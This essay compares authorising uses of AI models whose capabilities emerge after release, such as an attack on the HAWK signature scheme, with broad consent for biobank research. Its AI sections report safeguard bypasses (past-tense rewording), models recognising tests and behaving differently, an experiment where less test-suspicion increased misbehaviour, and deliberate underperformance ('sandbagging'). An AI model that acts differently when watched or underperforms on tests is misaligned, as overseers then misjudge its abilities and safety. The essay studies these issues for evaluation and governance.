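# Authorising uses of AI systems whose capabilities are discovered after release

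## How capabilities of an AI model come to light after release

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and has no single intended use. The same model can translate a contract, write software and answer questions about a medical record. Hospitals, companies and public bodies normally decide whether to allow a particular use before it begins, based on what people know about the model at the time. That knowledge is never complete. After models are released, sometimes months later, users and researchers keep finding that they can do things their developers did not know about.

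It is therefore unclear what someone has agreed to when they approve the use of a model. Medical research has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because people who give blood or tissue for storage have to agree to studies that no one has thought of yet. The problem is newer in AI, where even the basic terms are unsettled.

### Models, systems and the people concerned

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no clear and consistent definition of "AI model" or "AI system". They propose that a *model* consists of trained parameters and an architecture. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them, and the architecture is how the software combines them. A *system* is the model plus other components, including an interface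 for inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Two systems with the same model can do different things, and a deployer can add a search tool or remove a filter without changing the model.

*Release* means making a model available outside its developer, to everyone or to a chosen group. Developers sometimes use the word more narrowly. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, called its Claude Mythos Preview "unreleased" in the same April 2026 announcement that gave dozens of organisations access to it. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), a post of 29 July on a cryptography blog, also uses the word "unreleased". The wider meaning of release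 is more helpful to anyone deciding which uses to authorise, because people outside the company were by then running the model on real software. The developer of a hosted model keeps the parameters on its own computers and can change or end access, but anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model, and the developer cannot take them back.

A *capability* is something a model can do under some prompting, tools or further training, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. *Elicitation* is getting a model to show a capability it has. A *use* is what people do with a capability, and one capability can have many uses. For example, a model that writes good advertising copy can also write propaganda. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from using a capability it has, such as trained refusal or a filter on requests. *Authorisation* is a decision that a use may go ahead, with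 any conditions, made by someone with the authority to decide.

Several parties may have standing to authorise a use, or may be affected by the decision. The developer trains the model and chooses who gets it. The deployer, such as a bank or hospital, builds it into a service or workplace, and the user makes the requests. A regulator or another part of government may also intervene. For example, in 2026 Anthropic restored access to its Claude Mythos 5 model for a set of US organisations after the US government gave its approval, according to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

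The people whose data trained the model seldom had any say. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had collected to train its model. Sun and colleagues point out that the ban and its remedies applied to the service, although the data may already have become part of the model. Third parties may be harmed without ever using the system, as when someone else requests a fake intimate image of them.

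It is not always clear whether the maker of a model or the developers who build on it should answer for what the model does. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the behaviour.

### Three kinds of discovery

When people say that a model can do something new, they may be describing one of three events. Someone may have put a known capability to a new use, a known capability that a safeguard had blocked may have become accessible, or someone may have elicited a capability that nobody had seen before. News coverage tends not to distinguish between these events, although they call for different responses.

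StyleGAN is a clear example of a model being put to a new use after release. The chip company NVIDIA made this model, which generates photorealistic human faces, freely available in February 2019. Later that year, fake social media accounts were found using its faces as profile pictures. More testing would not have given warning of this use, because NVIDIA had built the model to generate faces. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recounts this case and a more alarming one, in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

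A developer can make more of a released model's capabilities available by deliberately relaxing its safeguards. Anthropic runs its models behind "blocking classifiers", automatic filters that stop requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 6 October 2026 the company opened an expanded programme in which qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access with reduced blocking. Those who qualify can use capabilities that the filters had withheld, without any change to the model.

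Other people bypass safeguards without being invited to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense defeated a model's safety training, and warns that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove. A refusal during testing is therefore evidence about the safeguard, but does not show what the model could do without it.

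### The HAWK attack

The best-documented recent case of an unseen capability comes from cryptography. A digital signature scheme lets a computer check that it is communicating with an authentic website or sender. HAWK was a new scheme designed to withstand attacks even by quantum computers. After two years of expert review, it had reached the third round of a competition held by NIST, the US standards institute, but no product used it yet. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model.

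The model had little expert help. One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in the branch of mathematics behind HAWK, ran several copies of the model in a closed environment with access to mathematical software and published papers. The researcher mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy dropped the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

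HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a puzzle about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether this was possible for HAWK. Mythos Preview found the symmetry. The designers' security proof still holds, as *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains, but they had overestimated how hard the puzzle was.

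Anthropic's "half" means that HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its former level of security. The estimated work needed for an attack fell by less than that might suggest. The technical paper on the result, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), gives a drop from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024, both still far beyond any computer. Only the smallest version, HAWK-256, became breakable in practice. Anthropic estimates that attacking it takes 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer, and Straznickas and Weis recovered a secret key in a few hours on a single server.

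The dates matter more than the mathematics for a question about permission. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It told HAWK's designers about the attack that month and made it public sixteen weeks after the April announcement. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's announcement on NIST's forum thanked the designers for helping to verify the result.

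Anthropic knew in April that Mythos Preview was extremely good at finding programmers' mistakes, including those in cryptographic software. Finding flaws in the underlying mathematics was a further step. Probably nobody had seriously tried to draw out this ability, as nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that testers looked for it before April and missed it. Other models also showed the ability when tested on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that academics and Anthropic published on 20 July. According to The Hacker News, five models broke between 65% and 86% of its easier schemes, and each broke between six and twelve of the full-strength ones.

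### Why tests before release leave capabilities unseen

Developers test their models before release, including for dangerous abilities. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described the limits of such testing as the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". They argued that a general-purpose model might be good at too many tasks for anyone to test them all, and that specific abilities can improve suddenly from one generation of models to the next, though they noted that the second claim was disputed. They also listed ways people had unlocked new abilities in models already on the market, including new styles of prompt, external tools and further training. Researchers have since measured the effects of several of these methods.

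A model's score depends on the test set-up, and a poor set-up can hide nearly all of the model's capability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a set of 2,189 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity limited each answer to five tokens (words or word fragments). The service that supplied OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below sixteen, so it returned an error message every time. The scoring software mistook stray letters in the error messages for answers and reported 0.3% accuracy. With the limit at sixteen, the same model scored 81.4%.

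A common reason for a low score is that nobody has yet found the right way to ask. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems, without any retraining, if the request ended with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train models to work through intermediate steps unprompted, but wording can still determine whether a capability shows. Alongside its HAWK result, Anthropic published one on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In the first runs, Mythos Preview gave up and reported that there was nothing easy to find in so well-studied a cipher. A researcher then wrote to the model that models tend to treat such problems as impossible and so do not try. In response, the model rewrote its own working set-up to search for new ideas. After several days and a few more short prompts, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster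 than the previous best. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not do this.

A model's capabilities also depend on the tools it can use. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on the tools available, and note that even a calculator and a search engine make a large difference. Engineers call the software that connects a model to its tools, and lets it plan and act over many steps, *scaffolding*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, in which changing the tools and scaffolding affected performance on certain tasks much more than moving from one model version to the next. A hospital or company that connects an approved model to a new database or program may therefore give it abilities that no test of the model alone would have shown.

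The best measurements concern computing power at run time. A model allowed more tokens on a problem can try more approaches, check its work and start again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six leading models from May 2025 to March 2026 far larger token budgets than testers usually allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and software summarised their earlier work so that they could carry on. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in five of those attempts it was told whether each answer was right.

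| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
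| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are rough figures, because their margins of error are nearly as wide as the gains themselves and the mathematics result rests on only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they were not, and few users have an answer key. The software engineering tests already allowed large budgets, which left less to gain. That explanation does not apply to medicine, where scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than six hundredfold. McFadyen and colleagues add that their methods were deliberately simple, so the gains are a lower bound on what extra computing power can achieve.

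Larger token budgets seem to matter most in hacking. With the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to move it into a higher risk category. An average run at the largest budget cost about $10, so a private user could easily afford a larger budget than a tester had used.

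The effect is not universal, even in this field. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes one model that repeatedly ran out of tokens on a set of hacking tasks but gained almost nothing from a much larger allowance, apparently because it used the extra tokens unproductively. AISI leaves open whether its result holds outside cybersecurity.

Further training can change the model itself, sometimes without a change of name. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial network. AISI then received a later checkpoint, or saved copy, of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that it also finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six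 of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic's partners received the stronger of two versions. The first published tests of "Mythos Preview" would therefore have covered a weaker model than the one partners had.

Many developers also let paying customers train their models further, and anyone with the right hardware can do the same to an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. Such training may create a new capability rather than reveal an existing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training elicits a capability if it only makes more reliable what the model could already reach,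 and creates one if it extends that reach. The distinction makes little difference to the risk of harm, since the model now has the capability either way. It matters more for deciding who should answer for the result, because a developer could in principle have found an ability that was already within reach, whereas a customer who trained in a new one created it.

### Models that recognise tests

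Test results are a reliable guide to a model's capabilities only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use, and this has become less certain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that leading models, when asked, can tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it became more common over the previous year for models to recognise tests, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

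Whether recognising a test changes what models do is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed findings. In one study, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused harmful requests more often because it had noted in its reasoning that it was being tested. Another study, of several open-weight models, found that such remarks had little effect on the answers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related experiment that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers adjusted the model so that it voiced less suspicion of being tested, it became more likely in some cases to misbehave in staged situations that gave it the opportunity.

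Counting how often models mention a test does not show how often they recognise one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that models very rarely mentioned a test in its experiments, but treats the count as a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* lends some support to that caution, citing an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

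Most of this evidence concerns whether a model is willing to refuse, deceive or break rules, rather than what it is able to do. Models also appear to be more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, according to one study in the same review. Test recognition is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a safeguard works than to doubt a measurement of ability. It is still some reason to doubt measurements of ability, because researchers have seen models underperform on tests in experiments, a pattern known as "sandbagging".

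Tests can also overstate how well a model will perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the poor match between test results and real use an "evaluation gap", and models often do worse in real use. In one medical study, models with strong test scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. An organisation that approves a model on its scores may therefore be wrong about both what the model does well and what else it can do.

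### A hospital and its discharge letters

Suppose a hospital approves a general-purpose model for one task, writing short summaries of the discharge letters that hospital doctors send to patients' family doctors. The hospital checks a sample of summaries for accuracy, sets rules on confidentiality and lets the wards begin. This is *purpose-bound permission*, which covers only uses that serve a purpose stated when the permission was given. Some months later, a member of staff asks the model a further question about one of the letters, and colleagues try the same question on others. They find that the model can infer from scattered details, such as a missed appointment or a muddled account of medicines, that a patient probably has undiagnosed dementia. The model and the letters are the same as before, but the people who signed the approval neither allowed this inference nor ruled it out, because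 they did not know it was possible. Running every letter through the model to look for dementia would be a new use, and it is not obvious whether the hospital can authorise it alone or also needs the agreement of the patients, who came in for something else.

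## Broad consent to unspecified research on stored samples

A biobank stores human samples and linked health data for many future studies. Unlike the hospital, which did not foresee the use its staff discovered, the people who run a biobank expect unforeseen uses from the start. They have to ask for blood, health records and permission before most of those studies have been thought of.

UK Biobank, one of the largest biobanks, holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million adults. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used it, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. When recruitment began in 2007, nobody could have listed those researchers' projects for the volunteers. Ethicists still disagree about whether people can validly consent to unspecified research, although most biobanks now assume they can.

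### Why biobanks gave up specific consent

Research ethics used to rely on *specific consent*, which is consent to one described study. Researchers told each participant the study's purpose and risks. Anyone who wanted to use a participant's blood sample in another study had to ask again.

*Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains why asking donors to consent to each new project became impractical. A biobank may supply dozens or even hundreds of new projects a year. It keeps samples for years or decades, and it collects them before most of the research is planned. Contacting every donor each time would use up money meant for research, and after twenty years some donors will have moved, died or developed dementia. Those who reply may also differ from those who do not, which can bias the results.

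Repeated requests can make consent worse, because people who receive too many may ignore them or agree without reading. *The ethics of biobanking* warns that consent could then become a mere "ritual". Some people would still have tolerated the requests. *Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) notes that some members of the public consulted before UK Biobank opened wanted a chance to opt out of individual studies that conflicted with their values.

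Most biobanks chose *broad consent* instead. The donor consents once to a stated range of future research, and a committee or similar body reviews each study under stated rules. *Blanket consent* sets no limits on future use. Critics sometimes treat the two as the same, and *The ethics of biobanking* raises the question of whether people would have reacted differently to broad consent if its supporters had called it "restricted consent".

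Two forms from Iceland show how specific consent can widen into broad consent. Árnason (2004), in *Coding and Consent*, describes how deCODE genetics, a private company, worked with doctors to collect blood from thousands of people for studies of diseases in families. People who signed form 1A allowed researchers to use their sample for one described study and then destroy it. Form 1B also allowed further research if the Data Protection Commission and the National Bioethics Committee approved it. The committee would let a new study go ahead without fresh consent if it met four conditions:

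- it was scientifically sound;
- it posed no risk to participants;
- it continued the original research or dealt with a related question;
- it would not have affected participants' decision to take part.

The last condition is the hardest to apply, since the committee has to guess what thousands of strangers would have said.

### The objection that broad consent is not informed

deCODE's plans went well beyond form 1B. The company wanted to combine its genetic data with family trees and with a new national database of medical records, in a country of about 290,000 people. Under a law passed in 1998, a patient's records would go into the database unless the patient opted out, and by June 2003 more than 20,000 people had done so. Many critics demanded informed consent instead. Árnason, a philosopher at the University of Iceland, argued that nobody could obtain it. His argument runs roughly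 as follows:

1. Consent to research is informed only if participants know the aims and methods, the foreseeable risks and benefits, how researchers will keep their data confidential, and that they may withdraw.
2. Most of this information has to concern a particular study, because only a particular study has definite aims, methods and risks.
3. When people join a biobank or database, nobody has planned the later studies.
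4. So nobody can give them this information when they join.
5. Whatever they agree to at that point, it is therefore not informed consent to the later studies.

"The more general the consent is, the less informed it becomes," Árnason writes.

This conclusion about what the donor has given does not settle whether the research may go ahead. Forbidding it would also require the view that research on people's samples or records is never acceptable without informed consent, which Árnason does not accept. He also considers asking people again before each study, but thinks this would be cumbersome and would put their privacy at risk, because the database was designed to hide their identities behind a code.

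Árnason's own proposal is a written authorisation based on general information. Before any records went into the database, people would learn what it would hold, who would have access, for what purposes, what the foreseeable risks were and how a committee would regulate the research. An ethics committee would then assess each study and waive informed consent only where the risk was minimal or absent. People could withdraw at any time, which he considers their most important protection. He rejects the opt-out system because it includes people who have never thought about the question. In a Gallup poll a month before the law passed, only 13% of Icelanders said they understood the issue well.

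Most later writers would call this proposal broad consent, so Árnason's disagreement with its defenders is largely about terminology. The terminology still matters, because people who hear that a project has "informed consent" may assume that the donors knew what researchers would do.

Other critics hold that consent is binding only if participants substantially understand what they are authorising. *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science* (Kaaya, 2025) traces this stricter view to the American bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who argued for it in 1986. If they are right, no form can secure valid consent to unknown uses, even if a committee supervises those uses well. Kaaya finds this standard too strict because it would also rule out many practices that seem morally acceptable.

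### Consenting to a kind of action, or to someone else's choice

The objection's weakest step is its claim that the information must concern a particular study. *The ethics of biobanking* replies that all consent is to types of action. A patient who agrees to an operation does not approve each movement of the surgeon's hand. If a researcher leaves halfway through an ordinary study and a colleague takes over, nobody thinks participants must consent again. These examples show that some generality is harmless, but they do not show how much, and consent to "health-related research" is far more general than consent that allows for a change of staff.

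Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, instead point out that people often let others choose for them, as when someone asks a friend to order for them in a restaurant. The person does not know what will arrive, but the choice to delegate is still their own. Someone who delegates needs to know how the other party will choose, what values will guide the choice and what it is meant to achieve. A biobank can tell donors all of this when they enrol. Sheehan and colleagues call the belief that only specific consent can be fully informed "the fallacy of specific consent".

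The restaurant example makes delegation look safer than it is in a biobank. The friend probably knows what the diner likes, and the diner can see the dish and send it back. A biobank committee has never met most donors, and a donor may never hear about a study they would have refused. These differences do not make delegation invalid, but they mean that a donor needs better information about the committee than a diner needs about a friend, and some way of finding out what the committee has decided.

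The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose work Barn discusses, holds that the purpose of consent is to give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. Giving them excessive information does not provide that assurance and may undermine it. In a 2007 book, Neil Manson and O'Neill described consent as a way of waiving, within limits, obligations that others would otherwise owe us. A donor who waives the rule against using their blood need not foresee every later use, but must understand what they are waiving.

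O'Neill also argues that people always consent to something under a description, so consent to a misleading description does not cover what happens. A broad description can be more accurate than a detailed one. Kaaya reaches a similar position from the theory of Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, who hold that consent has moral force if the procedure was fair, even if the person's understanding is incomplete. Broad consent is easier to justify under that theory, but biobanks can still fail to meet its standard of fairness. In biobank consent documents, Kaaya found some statements that plainly contradicted the legal or practical facts, and others that complied with the law but could still mislead donors about how researchers might use their data.

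Defenders of broad consent have usually attached conditions to it. In 2006 the Swedish ethicist Mats Hansson and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Oncology* that broad consent was acceptable if biobanks handled personal information safely, donors could withdraw and an ethics board approved every new study. *Ethics and biobanks*, Hansson's 2008 literature review, concluded that broad or general consent was becoming the generally preferred solution. Hansson was one of its leading advocates, but biobanks have since largely adopted it.

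### What donors need protection from

Mikkelsen and colleagues think it is a mistake to judge broad consent by how closely it resembles specific consent. Specific consent developed for research that could injure people, such as a trial in which volunteers exercise on a treadmill and have pieces of muscle removed. Once a biobank has taken a blood sample, the donor faces little further physical risk. The other risks are that personal information may leak or that researchers may use the sample for something the donor thinks is wrong.

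The risk of a leak depends mainly on how the biobank stores and shares data, and much less on the subject of any one study. A donor would learn little about that risk from a description of a new heart disease study. The biobank can explain its security and access rules at enrolment, and because it asks for consent only once, it is practical to do this face to face. Mikkelsen and colleagues therefore conclude that broad consent can inform donors about the main risk better than specific consent can.

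Broad consent may not ensure that later research fits donors' values. A statement of general aims cannot settle whether every donor will find each later project acceptable. Research methods and donors' views change, and many donors forget that they took part, which makes their right to withdraw of little use.

Mikkelsen and colleagues therefore defend only what they call "deep" broad consent. The biobank must state the core values that will guide its decisions. Reviewers must check separately whether each study falls within the consent, and must consider minority views as well as those of most donors. The biobank must also keep donors informed for as long as it holds their samples. Mikkelsen and colleagues prefer this form of consent to tiered, dynamic and meta-consent, which offer donors more choices.

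Mikkelsen and colleagues' argument is strongest where donors share an interest, such as the security of their data, and weaker where donors disagree about right and wrong. A committee may know that some donors object to research with military uses, but unless it asks, it cannot tell which ones, so it must either refuse the study for everyone or include the objectors against their wishes. Mikkelsen and colleagues admit that, without their safeguards, broad consent carries a real risk of including people in research they would have refused. Regular newsletters reduce that risk only for donors who read them and act in time.

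### Agreeing to be governed

Biobanks can tell donors who will choose the studies that use their samples, even when the studies themselves are not yet known. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, adopted in 2002 and revised in 2016, takes this approach. It allows people to validly consent to a biobank's purpose, governance arrangements, privacy protections and risks without consenting to each study. *Consent* (2021), a handbook chapter on health research, describes this as "really an agreement that others will govern the research". The Dutch bioethicists Sarah Boers and Annelien Bredenoord call it "consent for governance".

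This view avoids Árnason's objection, because the governance arrangements exist when the donor signs and staff can describe them. It also commits the biobank to more than a signature on a broad form would. If the donor has agreed to a particular way of making decisions, the biobank cannot change it and treat the agreement as unchanged.

Such changes have happened in Iceland and the UK. In 1999 Iceland's health minister suddenly removed the members of the National Bioethics Committee, most of whom academic institutions had nominated. By the time Árnason wrote, the government alone chose the members. UK Biobank had an independent Ethics and Governance Council to check that research served its aims and the public interest. Barn reports that an in-house Ethics Advisory Committee has since replaced it, and that another internal committee makes the main decisions on access. People involved with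 UK Biobank have described access to its data as "relatively permissive".

Sheehan and colleagues expect a biobank's governing body to include independent experts, patient representatives and members of the public. They accept that it may need to seek fresh consent in special circumstances, including changes to its policy on who can have access. But they let researchers and the governing body decide when to do so, so a donor still depends on the judgement of people whose own conduct may be the problem.

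The right to withdraw protects donors only partly. A donor who leaves UK Biobank can stop future use but cannot remove their data from finished studies or from datasets that researchers already hold, as Barn points out. Donors who have lost the mental capacity to decide cannot withdraw at all, which is a concern for UK Biobank because it recruited people in middle and later life.

### The Havasupai samples

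The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have high rates of diabetes. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe, many of whom understood that it was for diabetes research. The consent form referred more broadly to the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples to the Americas. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon.

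Members of the tribe sued after learning of these studies. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and to return the samples. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the form covered the research.

The form arguably covered the work on schizophrenia, but it is hard to see how it covered the work on migration, which is not a disorder. If O'Neill is right about descriptions, the form's wording does not settle even whether donors consented to the schizophrenia work, because donors who heard "diabetes" and signed a form about "disorders" may have consented only to what they heard.

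The case is stronger evidence against vague consent without supervision than against broad consent, though critics of broad consent often cite it. Sheehan and colleagues and the Declaration of Taipei require donors to knowingly hand later decisions to a body whose rules and values they can examine, and these donors had not done so. The case does support what Mikkelsen and colleagues write about values, because the later studies injured nobody physically and better data security would not have resolved the complaint. The research on origins also concerned the whole tribe, including members who had never given blood and so had no consent to withdraw.

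### UK Biobank, insurers and genetic testing companies

UK Biobank is a harder test, because it had a stated purpose, an access committee and ethics advice. Its consent form says the research aims to find better ways to prevent, detect and treat disease, and lists "the promotion of health throughout society" as a second aim. Donors permitted UK Biobank to store and use their samples and records for "health-related research purposes", even after they became incapacitated or died.

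In November 2023 The Observer, a British newspaper, reported that UK Biobank had given insurance companies access to its data several times between 2020 and 2023. Years earlier, critics had worried that insurers might use such data to discriminate against people with certain genes. Until February 2006, UK Biobank had promised on its website that insurers would not have access to individual results or even anonymised data. The Guardian's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* describes this as a pledge made repeatedly over four years.

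According to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers’ knowledge* (2023), UK Biobank answered that the pledge came before recruitment and that everyone who enrolled had received revised information. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, said that all participants had consented to the use of their data by approved researchers from "all types of academic and commercial organisations". The research had to be health-related and in the public interest. BioNews' *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies* reports that he also said an expert committee with independent ethics input had decided on access.

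Barn makes two separate arguments against this defence. The first is that the documents were misleading. They disclosed commercial use, but their examples were companies "looking for new treatments". UK Biobank also promised in a leaflet that insurers would not receive any individual's information, samples or test results. It meant that it would not pass on data about identifiable people, but many readers thought insurers would receive nothing. O'Neill's idea that patients should control how much they are told does not solve this problem, because donors could not have asked about an insurer's application without first imagining one.

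Barn also argues that some of the approved uses fall outside UK Biobank's stated purpose, regardless of what donors understood. Insurers have an interest in charging people at high genetic risk more, or in refusing to cover them. UK Biobank had indicated that it would be "virtually impossible" for the tobacco industry to qualify for access, and Barn thinks similar reasoning could apply to insurers. UK Biobank replied that research to assess disease risk more accurately is health-related and in the public interest.

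The argument about misleading documents is the stronger of the two. An insurer can do sound research on disease, and reasonable committees could disagree about whether that research serves the public. A set of examples that left out the very companies the public had been asking about is much harder to defend. The documents could have named insurers as possible users in one sentence, and people who objected could then have declined to join.

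A committee that checks who an applicant is still cannot know who will own the results three years later. UK Biobank gave the genetic testing company 23andMe access to data twice in 2022. In 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy and sought a buyer, and Barn thinks the sale would plausibly include tools it had developed with the help of UK Biobank data.

Some later uses are even further from what a committee reviews. In 2015 a researcher obtained UK Biobank data to study the genetics of traits including height and cognitive ability, and later co-founded a company that screens embryos. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, gained access in 2023. Barn cites an undercover investigation in which Heliospect claimed that its methods could raise the IQ of parents' future children by more than six points. Barn doubts that stricter ethical review would solve this, because reviewers cannot easily foresee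 what others will do with the findings. She suggests tightening access and warning donors at enrolment that approved research may lead to uses they find objectionable.

UK Biobank no longer accepts applications from insurance companies, according to *UK Biobank*, a guide for data users. Its Access Committee reviewed the policy on insurers in January 2025, with input from a group of participants, according to a UK Biobank newsletter. Supporters of consent for governance can point to this as evidence that a governing body can correct itself. But the change came more than a year after a newspaper exposed the practice, and it does not undo research already carried out.

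In *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues use another UK Biobank case to warn against fitting new research to old consent. A committee that checks only whether a form's wording covers a proposal may overlook how well the proposal matches what participants understood they were agreeing to. For example, "health-related research" can cover an insurer's study.

UK Biobank has also had problems with security, which is central to Mikkelsen and colleagues' argument. In April 2026, sellers advertised participants' health data on e-commerce platforms owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on health data in England, said she was "profoundly concerned". In June, an oversight committee report from UK Biobank (2026) made nine recommendations, which the biobank's board accepted. The incident supports the claim that donors' main risk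 lies in how a biobank is run, and it shows that describing safeguards to donors does not protect them unless the safeguards work.

### What US and European law allow

The main US regulation on federally supported research, known as the Common Rule, has explicitly allowed broad consent since a revision that took effect in 2018. Researchers can ask people once for permission to store identifiable samples and information and use them in later studies. The consent must state how long the material may be stored and used, but this period can be indefinite. Researchers have little reason to seek broad consent, because if they remove the details that identify people, they may use the samples without asking or telling anyone.

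European law is more cautious. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific. Recital 33, one of the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation, nevertheless allows people to consent to certain areas of scientific research if researchers cannot fully identify the purpose when they collect the data. The European Data Protection Board, which promotes consistent application of the law, has made clear that this does not extend to blanket consent for research of every kind. Broad consent can cover several projects if they fall within its scope and researchers add safeguards.

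Consent is also not the only legal basis for using health data in Europe. UK Biobank asks people for consent to take part, but under the UK's version of the GDPR it relies on "legitimate interests" and the public interest to process their data. So its use of the data may be lawful even if donors misunderstood the form, as Barn acknowledges. That does not answer her moral complaint, because donors who signed a consent form probably thought the research depended on their consent.

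Neither system requires a biobank to ask donors again after a fixed period. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old gives blood and lets researchers see all their future medical records. Twenty years later, those records may include a mental illness, an addiction or violence at home, and the donor may have forgotten signing anything. Some legal scholars would therefore limit access to future identifiable records to a period such as five years, after which the biobank would have to ask again. They argue that electronic messages now make asking again feasible. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU law on sharing health records, limits researchers' permits to ten years. Permits can be extended for up to another ten, but researchers request the extension from an official body, not from the patient.

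A five-year limit would lose some data, because some people would refuse or fail to reply. Its supporters accept this loss to give donors a real right to leave. But the limit would apply only to new records. If a donor never answered, researchers could go on using the blood sample and the older records, including for kinds of research nobody had thought of when the donor enrolled.

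## Tiered, dynamic and meta-consent

A donor who gives broad consent decides once and leaves every later decision to other people. Bioethicists have proposed several ways to give donors more say without asking all of them about every study. In *tiered consent*, donors accept or refuse categories of future research. In *dynamic consent*, they learn of new uses through a digital platform, where they can change their choices. In *meta-consent*, they choose the kind of consent researchers must seek for each kind of study.

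Suppose a woman gives blood to a biobank for cancer research. Eight years later, a university team wants to use her sample to study how radiation damages DNA. The army is paying for the study because it hopes to treat soldiers exposed to radiation, although the results may also help cancer patients having radiotherapy. The woman is a pacifist and would refuse to help any army, but nobody at the biobank knows this. Whether she gets a chance to refuse depends partly on the model of consent and partly on how the biobank has set it up.

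### Choosing categories at enrolment

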